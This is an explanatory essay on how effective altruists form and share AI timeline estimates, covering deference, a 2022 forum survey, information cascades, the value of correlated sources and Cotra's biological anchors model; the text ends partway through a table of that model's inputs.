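# How effective altruists form estimates of AI timelines, and what those estimates are worth as information

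## What an AI timeline estimate is and when one is worth having

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and donors to global health charities, and many of its members now regard advanced AI as the most pressing problem. Their estimates of when such AI will arrive affect which causes they choose, how they plan their careers and how fast they spend money. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers advice organisation, gave the plausible arrival of AGI within a decade as a reason to put its new work into AI and do little or no research on careers in other fields. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people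 do.) The same announcement suggests that readers check whether their actions match their best-guess timelines and whether their work should produce results sooner. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, gives experts' shortened timelines as the first reason for making AI grants faster.

A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. Besides AGI, the level people most often name is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In conversation, people usually reduce the distribution to a single year ("my timelines are 2032"), which leaves out much of the information in it.

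### A distribution over dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes the whole curve. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who argues that everyone's distribution should be broad, described Kokotajlo's in 2026. The event is the arrival of an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The curve peaks in 2028, so that is the most likely single year, yet Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on the event having happened by then. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. The 80% interval, which runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance, stretched from 2027 to some time after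 2050. Ord also cut the curve up by American presidential terms:

| Period | Kokotajlo's probability that the event falls in it |
|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

(Kokotajlo has since moved the curve. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's medians for this milestone came forward by about a year and a half.)

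A single year leaves out much of this forecast. Someone who reports "2028" is giving a year by which Kokotajlo thought the event probably would not have happened. "2030" is better, but most listeners will take it to mean 2029 to 2031 and miss both the 10% chance that the event happens by 2027 and the 10% chance that it takes 25 years or more. Those tails can matter more for planning than the middle does. Two forecasters may both have a median of 2030, but if one puts 5% on the years after 2037 and the other puts 24%, only the second has much reason to start a project that needs twelve years to produce results.

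Comparing different summary figures can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. After the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model produced when every parameter was set to its median, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The most likely year and the median are two years apart within a single forecast of Kokotajlo's, so a reporter who compares one with the other can find a two-year delay when nobody has changed their mind. The papers also credited Kokotajlo with dates that came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but seeing that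 change requires comparing medians for the same person and the same event.

The last condition, that the estimate be about one event, is the easiest to overlook. In January 2026 Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was January 2035, while his median for an "Automated Coder" was early 2032. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Both forecasts are Lifland's, so the three-year gap comes from the definitions and not from any disagreement. When two people's numbers differ, some of the gap may also come from definitions. Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. The medians alone don't show how much of the eight-year gap between Ord and Kokotajlo comes from their definitions.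 *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen common mistakes that Ord sees, including forecasting very different things under the same words and forecasting what *could* happen instead of what *will*.

The AI Futures Project has itself mixed estimates of when AI could reach a milestone with estimates of when it will. In August 2026 it announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its documents had implied otherwise, though some of its forecasters had been making this assumption all along. The August dates are therefore not fully comparable with the earlier ones, even though the milestones have the same names.

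A precise definition, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the event easier to check. Ord objects that this definition leads forecasters to estimate how hard the last 1% of those jobs will be, which may depend on legal liability or personal relationships and has little to do with the deadline for making AI safe. A looser definition can be more relevant to the decision, but people may argue for years about whether the event has happened. Comparisons of sources should always give each estimate's definition alongside the number.

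### Independent impressions and deference

Even once the event is defined, a person can truthfully give two medians for its date, one based on their independent impression and the other on their all-things-considered view. Aird (2021) explains the difference in *Independent impressions*. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. It can include other people's reasons, so far as the person knows them, but not the fact that those people hold the view. The all-things-considered view also counts that fact, weighted by how trustworthy the others seem. Deference is shifting one's estimate towards someone else's because that person holds it.

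Suppose a grantmaker works through the evidence and arrives at a median of 2031. Four colleagues whose judgement she respects have medians between 2036 and 2045. She knows their reasons and finds them weak, but they may have noticed something she missed, so she plans around a median of 2035. Her independent impression is the 2031 median, and her all-things-considered view is four years later because she defers partly to her colleagues.

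Aird advises people to track both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, and to act on the latter. Aird also advises them to feel free to report their independent impression even where experts disagree with it, and to make clear which of the two they are reporting. This is meant to prevent information cascades, in which each person follows those before them and their own evidence never reaches the group. If the grantmaker tells a newcomer only "2035", and the newcomer has already heard from the same four colleagues, the newcomer's estimate counts those colleagues' opinions twice and hardly counts the evidence that pointed the grantmaker to 2031.

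One reader objected to the advice about action. If people acted on their own impressions, the reader argued, the community's careers would spread out roughly as its opinions do, whereas people who all act on a similar blended view may crowd into the most likely scenario. The reader added that people understand their own reasons better than borrowed ones, and so will carry out the plan better. Aird agreed with the point about understanding but answered that labour is not interchangeable. Alice and Bob may each be far better suited to the work the other thinks important, and then both may do best to swap. A group can also avoid crowding by keeping its uncertainty in view and deliberately spreading its people over several scenarios. Another reader raised a doubt that seems to me harder to answer. This reader suspected that nobody can keep the two views separate for long, because opinions people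 adopt out of deference later feel like their own intuitions. If so, the "independent" medians that people report already include some of their friends' opinions.

The AI Futures Project uses "all-things-considered" in a slightly different sense, for a forecast that includes any adjustment to its model's output. Lifland's January median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Lifland based this adjustment on his own reasoning, without deferring to anyone. Kokotajlo's August forecast openly includes some deference. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested that the extra speed AI gives programmers was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, which the AI Futures Project describes as "partly deferring" to two researchers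 who thought the growth was slower.

### What goes into an estimate

Most forecasters combine several of the following inputs:

- Compute and cost trends show when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, though in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) the researcher Ajeya Cotra granted that a shortage of data or training environments could still hold it up.
- Benchmark and productivity trends track what AI can do, for example the length of the software tasks it completes, or how much it speeds up programmers.
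- Base rates are the frequencies with which comparable events, such as earlier technological revolutions, have happened in the past.
- Expert opinion comes from surveys such as the repeated panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting.
- Other people's estimates enter through deference, whether or not the forecaster mentions it.

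### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much better one expects to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Let *w* stand for a possible world (here, a date at which AGI arrives), *a* for an action, *u(a, w)* for how good the result is if one takes that action in that world, and *k* for a possible finding. Then

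$$\text{VOI}=\sum_k P(k)\,\max_a\sum_w P(w\mid k)\,u(a,w)\;-\;\max_a\sum_w P(w)\,u(a,w)$$

The term after the minus sign is the expected result of the best action given present beliefs. The term before it is the expected result when the decision-maker sees the finding, revises the probabilities and then picks the best action again, averaged over all possible findings. The cost of the research must still be subtracted from the difference.

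Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that the informal definition of the value of information, the change in expected value from before learning something to after, can mislead. A person who learns that AGI is two years away may expect a worse future than she did the day before and still be glad she found out. The value of a particular finding is the expected value of the action she now chooses minus that of the action she would have chosen without it, both calculated with her revised probabilities. This difference is zero if she keeps her plan and positive if she has reason to change it. Its average over the possible findings is the formula above.

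Suppose a student is choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job in AI policy that starts now. If she would take the job whether the chance of AGI within five years were 20% or 60%, a study that can only move her estimate within that range is worth nothing to her, however good it is. But even a modest study may be worth a lot if her choice would change at 30% and her current estimate is 28%.

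Much therefore depends on how far an estimate is likely to move. The effective altruism wiki's entry on *Credal resilience* calls a credence more resilient the less one expects it to change in response to new evidence. A credence can be resilient and still be as uncertain as possible. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and no amount of study will change it. Timeline estimates have been both wide and easy to move. Lifland's median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Low resilience means that research could be useful, but also that a plan based on this quarter's median may look odd by next quarter.

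### Three questions for any source

People know something before they see a new estimate, so the probabilities in the formula should reflect the sources they already have. A new source can then fail to help in different ways, and each suggests a question to ask about that source.

The value of an estimate depends on the accuracy of its source. If the source's dates have no connection with the real ones, a reader who knows this will learn nothing from it. A reader who trusts it anyway may end up worse off, because information is guaranteed not to hurt only if the reader judges its reliability correctly. Accuracy is hard to check because most forecasts of AGI are for dates that haven't arrived yet, but one can check shorter forecasts by the same kinds of people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this with a survey that asked people to predict a year of AI progress.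 A good score over one year is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't show whether anyone can forecast ten years ahead.

Even an accurate estimate adds nothing for a reader who has already taken into account all the evidence behind it, and treating it as new evidence is double counting. Coefficient Giving attributed its author's shorter timelines largely to rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, and revenue growth. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier, citing faster progress in agentic coding and Anthropic's growing revenue. These two estimates rest largely on the same evidence, so the second adds much less than an independent estimate would.

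A timeline estimate is worth having if it could change a decision. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" in its announcement with "AGI within the next decade", because it had come to put more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, but it kept its strategy. The revision was worth little or nothing for the organisation's choice of cause, but it might decide the question for a student on its website who is wondering whether they would finish a five-year doctorate in time.

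## Whose estimates forum users rely on: a survey from 2022

By the autumn of 2022 it had become fashionable in effective altruism to ask people for their AI timelines, and to have an answer ready. Sam Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubted that many of the answers were people's own work. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke guessed that only a small fraction of those who gave a number had formed an independent impression. If so, everyone was adjusting to everyone else's number as though it were fresh research, when all of it might go back to the same ten people. (Ten was an illustration. Clarke hadn't counted.)

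Clarke expected overconfidence to follow. Someone who has heard "around 2040" from fifteen acquaintances feels she has fifteen reasons to believe it, and becomes less willing to revise her estimate than she should be. Members of a community who keep hearing the same few views can come to think the question is more or less settled. Clarke also worried that groups of friends would converge on a date just because they talk to each other a lot, but acknowledged in a footnote that this could be useful, since someone should be doing serious work based on each of several assumptions. People who never mention that they are deferring also don't have to check whether they are doing it sensibly.

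One commenter had seen this pattern in 2018. More than a dozen people said that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and when the commenter asked why they thought so, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The commenter tracked down a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The commenter no longer remembers the threshold, but Hassabis was right, and AI passed it about a year later. The people who trusted the prediction were right to believe it, but they amounted to something close to one source, because they would all have been wrong if Hassabis had been.

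### The survey

Clarke published a short online questionnaire with the post, asking whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents could give their own view as an answer. The questionnaire was open to anyone, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong (a neighbouring forum about reasoning and AI) filled it in during October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

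Two answers were far ahead, as Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported: the respondent's own view, and Ajeya Cotra, whose report for Open Philanthropy had estimated when AI developers could afford as much computation as a brain or its evolution had needed. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Then came four people:

- Daniel Kokotajlo
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher
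- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy

Respondents mentioned each of the four at least about twice as often as anyone else, and nobody outside the four got more than about a quarter of Cotra's mentions. Clarke also tried scoring the answers, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

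Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, then grouped the people and organizations whose views seemed to rest on similar assumptions. McCaffary's *AI timelines deference*, the code behind the charts, lists two signs of this, writing the same report and repeatedly saying similar things in public. Cotra, her report (which some people had named separately), Karnofsky and Christiano formed an "Open Philanthropy cluster". Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own. Three of the five most-named people belonged to the Open Philanthropy cluster, so a respondent who put Cotra first, Karnofsky second and Christiano third may have been relying on little more than one source.

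Even so, there was more variety than Clarke had expected. But Clarke suspected that some of the less-mentioned people defer to the well-known ones, in which case the tally understates how much people deferred.

The high score for "own view" needs the most caution. Clarke thought that people with their own views might have been more eager to respond, partly because having one is "cool". A reader, jtm, added that anonymity wouldn't remove this pressure, since people also dislike admitting to themselves that they have no view. jtm suggested reading the results as a record of whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent came close to confirming this, saying they had probably put down "inside view" when what they had was confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had still reached them indirectly.

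Clarke lists other limits. The respondents were self-selected and probably don't represent forum users, let alone the people who make decisions based on timelines. They were asked to name the people they relied on but not to say how much they relied on each, so someone who follows Cotra completely looks the same as someone who leans slightly towards her. They also weren't told how much of an argument they had to check before a view counted as their own. The survey is decent evidence that a few names dominated these forums in 2022, but it can't show that all the estimates went back to ten people, because it didn't cover whom those people relied on in turn.

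### The weights Epoch's staff chose

Staff at the research organisation Epoch AI ranked the sources differently. Epoch's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), posted that January, covers ten published timelines for transformative or general AI, five from explicit models and five from people's judgement. Eight of Epoch's staff gave each timeline a weight. For a model, the weight was how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right. For a forecaster or group, it was how likely they thought the source was to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The weights for the five judgement-based forecasts were as follows.

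| Source | Event forecast | Median | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | AI passes a hostile Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Artificial general intelligence, as the site's question defines it | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
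| Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast | Transformative AI | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment on the survey results that Epoch's staff relied more on Samotsvety and Metaculus, and less on Cotra, than Clarke's respondents did. Epoch AI explains that most of its staff knew Samotsvety and Metaculus and trusted their forecasting. Clarke, however, thought it was good that forum users gave Metaculus little weight. The two exercises aren't directly comparable, because Epoch left out Kokotajlo, whose forecast came with less explanation, and its staff couldn't choose their own view. Among the models, Epoch's staff still gave Cotra's report the most weight,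 an average of 0.50 against 0.28 for the runner-up, though one staff member gave it 0.14 and another 0.83.

The forecasts in the table also overlap. Cotra's personal forecast comes from an updated version of her report's model, Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review, and Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. The medians of 2039, 2040 and 2043 look like agreement among three sources, but one reader of the review wished it were easier to tell how independent they were. Epoch combined the five forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of their odds and got a median of 2045. This kind of average doesn't become more certain just because more sources agree, so the overlap shouldn't have made the result overconfident, but it does give shared evidence more influence than the weights suggest.

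### Whom the most-followed people follow

Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to engineers there and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. AI agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She wrote that Greenblatt and the engineers understood the arguments she cared about as well as she did and had far more practice with the newest systems, which she didn't use regularly in her work. She trusted staff at AI companies less, because she found them less rigorous about those arguments and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. According to Wiblin's notes to an interview recorded that October, she has since joined METR. Anyone who still relies on Cotra's timelines is therefore partly relying on METR and Redwood, so the three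 are not independent sources.

Kokotajlo's cluster isn't fully separate either. He regards his work as building on Cotra's, and remembers going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought right, and getting a median of about 2030, compared with about 2050 in her report. A critic replied that his models obviously don't build on hers. The same framework can evidently give very different dates, so following both people has some value. But where the framework is wrong, for example in treating the cost of computation as the thing to forecast, both estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

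### Double counting and cascades

When people learn from each other's estimates, they can double count evidence the group already has, which gives it too much weight. They can also start an information cascade, which keeps new evidence out. These problems need different solutions.

The first problem is double counting, which can make someone far too confident even when everyone has been honest with her. A woman with no evidence of her own thinks it equally likely that AGI will or won't arrive by 2035. Three friends each tell her 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. A commenter under Clarke's post recommends that someone in her position multiply her own odds by the other person's. Doing this for all three friends would take her to 27 to 1, or about 96%. That would be right if each friend had started from even odds and studied separate evidence. But if all three got their number from the same podcast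 guest, she has heard one opinion and should be at 75%.

People can even mistake their own evidence for new support when it comes back to them inside someone else's estimate. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites older work on this problem in networks that pass estimates back and forth. Two friends who compare timelines every few months can each count their own evidence again this way without noticing.

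In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model of herd behaviour, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch separately published another, calling the effect an informational cascade. Suppose 101 people say in turn whether AGI will arrive before or after 2035. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the hints behind them. When the evidence is balanced, people go with their own hint. If the first two both say "after", the third has two hints for "after" and at most one for "before", so she says "after" whatever her own hint is. The fourth knows this, so she learns nothing from the third's answer and also says "after", as does everyone who follows, regardless of their own hints.

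The chance that this group settles on the wrong answer is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31%. If all 101 had written down their hints and taken the majority, they would have been wrong about 2% of the time. Nobody in the line made a mistake. Even later speakers who know that the crowd's agreement reflects only two hints are more likely to be right if they go along with it.

The problem is less severe in real conversations about timelines, because people report years and probabilities instead of one of two answers, which conveys some of their private evidence. People disagree about which way any cascade has pushed the community. In an exchange that predates the survey, Kokotajlo blamed cascades for making timelines too long. He had once asked readers of a post for both their independent and their all-things-considered views, and the independent timelines were notably shorter. He called this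 poll weak evidence, and the readers of his posts are not a random sample. He added that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet about it. His opponent feared that presenting short timelines as what reasonable people believe, without public arguments to back them, would start a cascade towards early dates.

### How many independent sources a crowd is worth

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much information overlapping sources contain. They treated each source as an estimate with some error, and asked how many fully independent sources would give the same precision. For *n* equally good sources, where any two have errors with correlation *r*, the answer in Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, is

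$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

A correlation of 0 means that one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all the sources miss by the same amount in the same direction.

The formula follows from splitting each source's error into two parts. If the error has variance *σ²*, then *rσ²* of that variance is common to all sources and (1 − *r*)*σ²* is specific to that source. Averaging *n* sources shrinks the individual part to (1 − *r*)*σ²*/*n* but leaves the common part unchanged. Dividing *σ²* by the sum of these two parts gives the effective number of sources. As *n* grows, the individual part shrinks toward zero and the effective number approaches its upper limit, 1/*r*.

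| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 50 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, fifty sources are worth 50/25.5, or just under two, independent sources. The first ten are already worth 1.8, so the next forty add almost nothing. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call the result surprising and say that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same limit of 1/*r* for experts who give probabilities instead of quantities.

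An example illustrates how large the overconfidence Clarke worried about could be. Suppose fifty people's medians each miss the true date by about eight years (one standard deviation). A reader who assumes their errors are independent will expect the average to be off by 8/√50, or about 1.1 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will be off by about 5.7 years. Wrongly assuming independence doesn't change the reader's best guess, but it makes her range about a fifth as wide as it should be.

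Nobody knows the right *r* for AI timelines, because measuring it requires knowing the forecasters' errors, and AGI hasn't arrived. Other fields give a rough idea. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five facts. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies cited in the paper found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures may overstate the correlation between errors, because two people who both forecast well will agree even if their errors are unrelated. If the errors of the thirteen at *Time* had a correlation of 0.6, their forecasts together gave about as much information as those of 1.6 independent forecasters.

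Broomell and Budescu also model where such correlations come from. In their model, each expert weighs several pieces of evidence and adds some noise. The more correlated the pieces of evidence are, the more the experts agree, even if they weigh them differently. This matters for Clarke's argument because the evidence about AI is correlated too. Spending on chips, benchmark scores and companies' revenue have been rising together, so two people could work independently for months and still make much the same error. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the similar example of financial consultants who all work from one dataset. If fewer people borrowed their opinions, *r* would fall, but probably to nowhere near zero.

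The formula assumes that every pair of sources overlaps equally, which Clarke's clusters suggest is false. In an example with invented numbers, the five most-named people are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within the Open Philanthropy cluster and 0.3 for all other pairs. The best possible combination of the five is then about as accurate as 1.9 independent sources. It gives the cluster's three members, Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, a combined weight of 38%, compared with 60% in a simple average, and gives Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo 31% each.

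The best source to add is therefore not always the most accurate one available. If someone already relies on one good forecaster, adding a second who is just as good, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, gives her the equivalent of 1.1 independent sources. Adding an outsider whose errors have twice the variance but are independent gives her 1.5. Clemen and Winkler found that when sources are dependent, the value of the information from each further source can fall very fast, and even an unlimited number may be worth far less than knowing the answer. A funder who already has ten forecasts by people who read the same forums would gain little from buying an eleventh, unless it used evidence the others lacked.

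### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to others is still reasonable for the person who does it. Most people who need a timeline estimate have jobs that leave no time to study compute trends or test AI agents, and someone who does study them will usually be closer to the truth. In the cascade model, a person who joins the crowd is right 69% of the time, compared with 60% if she follows her own hint. The harm is to everyone who comes after her and never learns what her hint was. Cotra made the same kind of choice when she decided to follow people with more practical experience, and it would be odd to expect more self-reliance from a part-time reader of the forum.

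Deferring to others also harms the individual, in a subtler way. One of Clarke's commenters describes a person who throws away her own model of AI progress and adopts a better-informed friend's estimate, such as 2040. Her estimate may now be slightly more accurate, but she no longer knows how to revise it. If an AI system unexpectedly completes a week-long project, she can't work out what that implies for her estimate, as she could have with a model of her own. She has to wait for her friend to give a new estimate, and she may miss it.

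People also find it hard to notice when they are deferring. The same commenter argues that when a respected person says AGI is near and gives technical reasons, listeners think they are weighing the reasons when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The reasons they hear also depend on whether the speaker would pass on counterarguments and on how the listener came to be talking to that person. Clarke replied to a similar point that being persuaded by an argument doesn't count as deference. That settles how the word is used, but people who can't tell whether they were persuaded or simply trusted the speaker will still misreport which it was.

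Another commenter described the reverse habit, "anti-deference", in which a group treats a critic's doubts as a reason to believe the opposite. If Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, readers who don't respect him may move their dates earlier. The milder form is to ignore whole fields, such as mainstream cognitive science or the history of technology, because few people in the movement come from them. This keeps *r* high in Clemen and Winkler's formula, since people in those fields would make different kinds of errors.

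Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, recommends a form of deference that avoids most of the overconfidence. He argues that when well-informed people continue to disagree, a person with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any of her peers sees the matter more clearly than she does. He suggests that one could do a lot worse than to mix the whole distributions of three experts who disagree: Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects much later dates. Mixing distributions keeps their spread, whereas multiplying odds, as in the example of the three friends, makes the result sharper with each added estimate. If two of the three experts shared most of their evidence, the mixture would lean too far towards them, but it would still be wide.

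### Saying whom one follows

Clarke recommends that people without time to form a view say whom they follow and how, and that anyone who asks for a number also ask where it came from. A listener who hears three friends name the same source can then count it once rather than three times. Clarke's examples of good answers include one from a person who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework, got a median of 2030, and hasn't checked all its assumptions. In another, the person admits to having no view and not knowing whom to trust. The remedy takes little effort, but people may not answer. One commenter had spent the previous year asking people whom they deferred to and had mostly got no reply.

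Naming sources deals with double counting but not with cascades, because the speaker's own evidence stays hidden. Aird's advice to report independent impressions addresses that, and Greenblatt partly follows it in a comment under Ord's essay. He gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He says he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deference, to avoid "deference cascades". Deference makes his distribution a little wider and its median later, though it also raises his probability of very short timelines. He doesn't think the difference matters much for decisions.

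Greenblatt's practice passes on more of his own evidence to readers, and because he says what he is doing, they won't mistake the numbers for his final view. But readers can't work out from "somewhat closer" how much to adjust the numbers, and he adds that he can't fully separate his own view from his final one, since his own comes from talking to a wide range of people. Readers would learn more if he published both medians and a list of those people. Doing so would also matter more for him than for most, since Cotra is among those who have said they follow him.

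## An estimate built from a model: Cotra's biological anchors report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) was the outside source that forum users named most often in 2022. Cotra released this report on transformative AI (TAI) as a draft in the summer of 2020, in four online documents with spreadsheets attached. She asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its key charts on Twitter. According to one later reader, people accepted its median without question anyway. Few people still defend that median, about 2050, and Cotra no longer does. But outsiders can compare the model's inputs with several years of data, which is rare for a timeline estimate.

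Older forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil emphasised the year when computers would match the brain's processing power, as Open Philanthropy noted when introducing its own research on the brain. A computer that powerful could run a brain-sized network, but training the network first would take far more computation. Cotra therefore forecast when a developer could afford the training. She had to estimate how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and how much computation the largest project could buy each year. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

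### The computation needed with 2020 methods

Three of Cotra's six anchors come from one formula:

$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the network does per subjective second, the time it takes to do one second's worth of human thinking. Cotra started with a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra then raised her estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. *P* is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. She estimated it at about 3 × 10¹⁴ from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. *KP*^α is the number of data points needed to train the network, where α is about 0.8, extrapolated from smaller networks.

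*H*, the effective horizon length, is how much experience makes up one data point. A next-word prediction can be scored almost immediately, but a network learning to run a long project may need subjective months before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the formula into three anchors by horizon length and added three other anchors.

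| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, scaled up about a thousandfold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with data points lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The formula, with data points lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
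| Long horizon | The formula, with data points lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The evolution figure assumes 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra increased the lifetime anchor a thousandfold because neural networks need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She wrote that she chose the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily".

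Before weighting the anchors, Cotra set the probability that training would take less than 10²³ FLOP to zero. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained such a system or made a great deal of money from something close to it. She also reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

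The weights are judgements. Cotra considered the long-horizon anchor a cautious default, but gave the medium horizon twice as much weight because researchers might find ways to teach long tasks through shorter ones. She gave 10% to the last row, where the model assumes that no transformative AI arrives this century, though she could see someone defending 25%.

### From a requirement to a date

Better algorithms reduce the requirement over time. Cotra assumed that it halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and that the total reduction levels off at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold. For the medium horizon, she chose a halving time of two years and a maximum reduction of a thousandfold.

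Meanwhile, developers can afford more computation. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years until 2040 and growing more slowly after that, up to a cap of 1% of GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. The probability for each year is then

$$P(t)=\sum_i w_i\,\Pr\big(R_i(t)\le C(t)\big)$$

where *w* is an anchor's weight, *R* is the computation it requires in year *t*, and *C* is what the largest project can buy that year. Each *R* is a wide distribution, so an anchor adds its weight to the total gradually. The sum can't exceed 90%.

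The model gives a probability of about 8% that somebody could afford the training run by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). The probability crosses 50% in 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050.

Few of the inputs are measurements in any strict sense:

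| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The brain's computation | Measured loosely, from counts of synapses and how often they fire |
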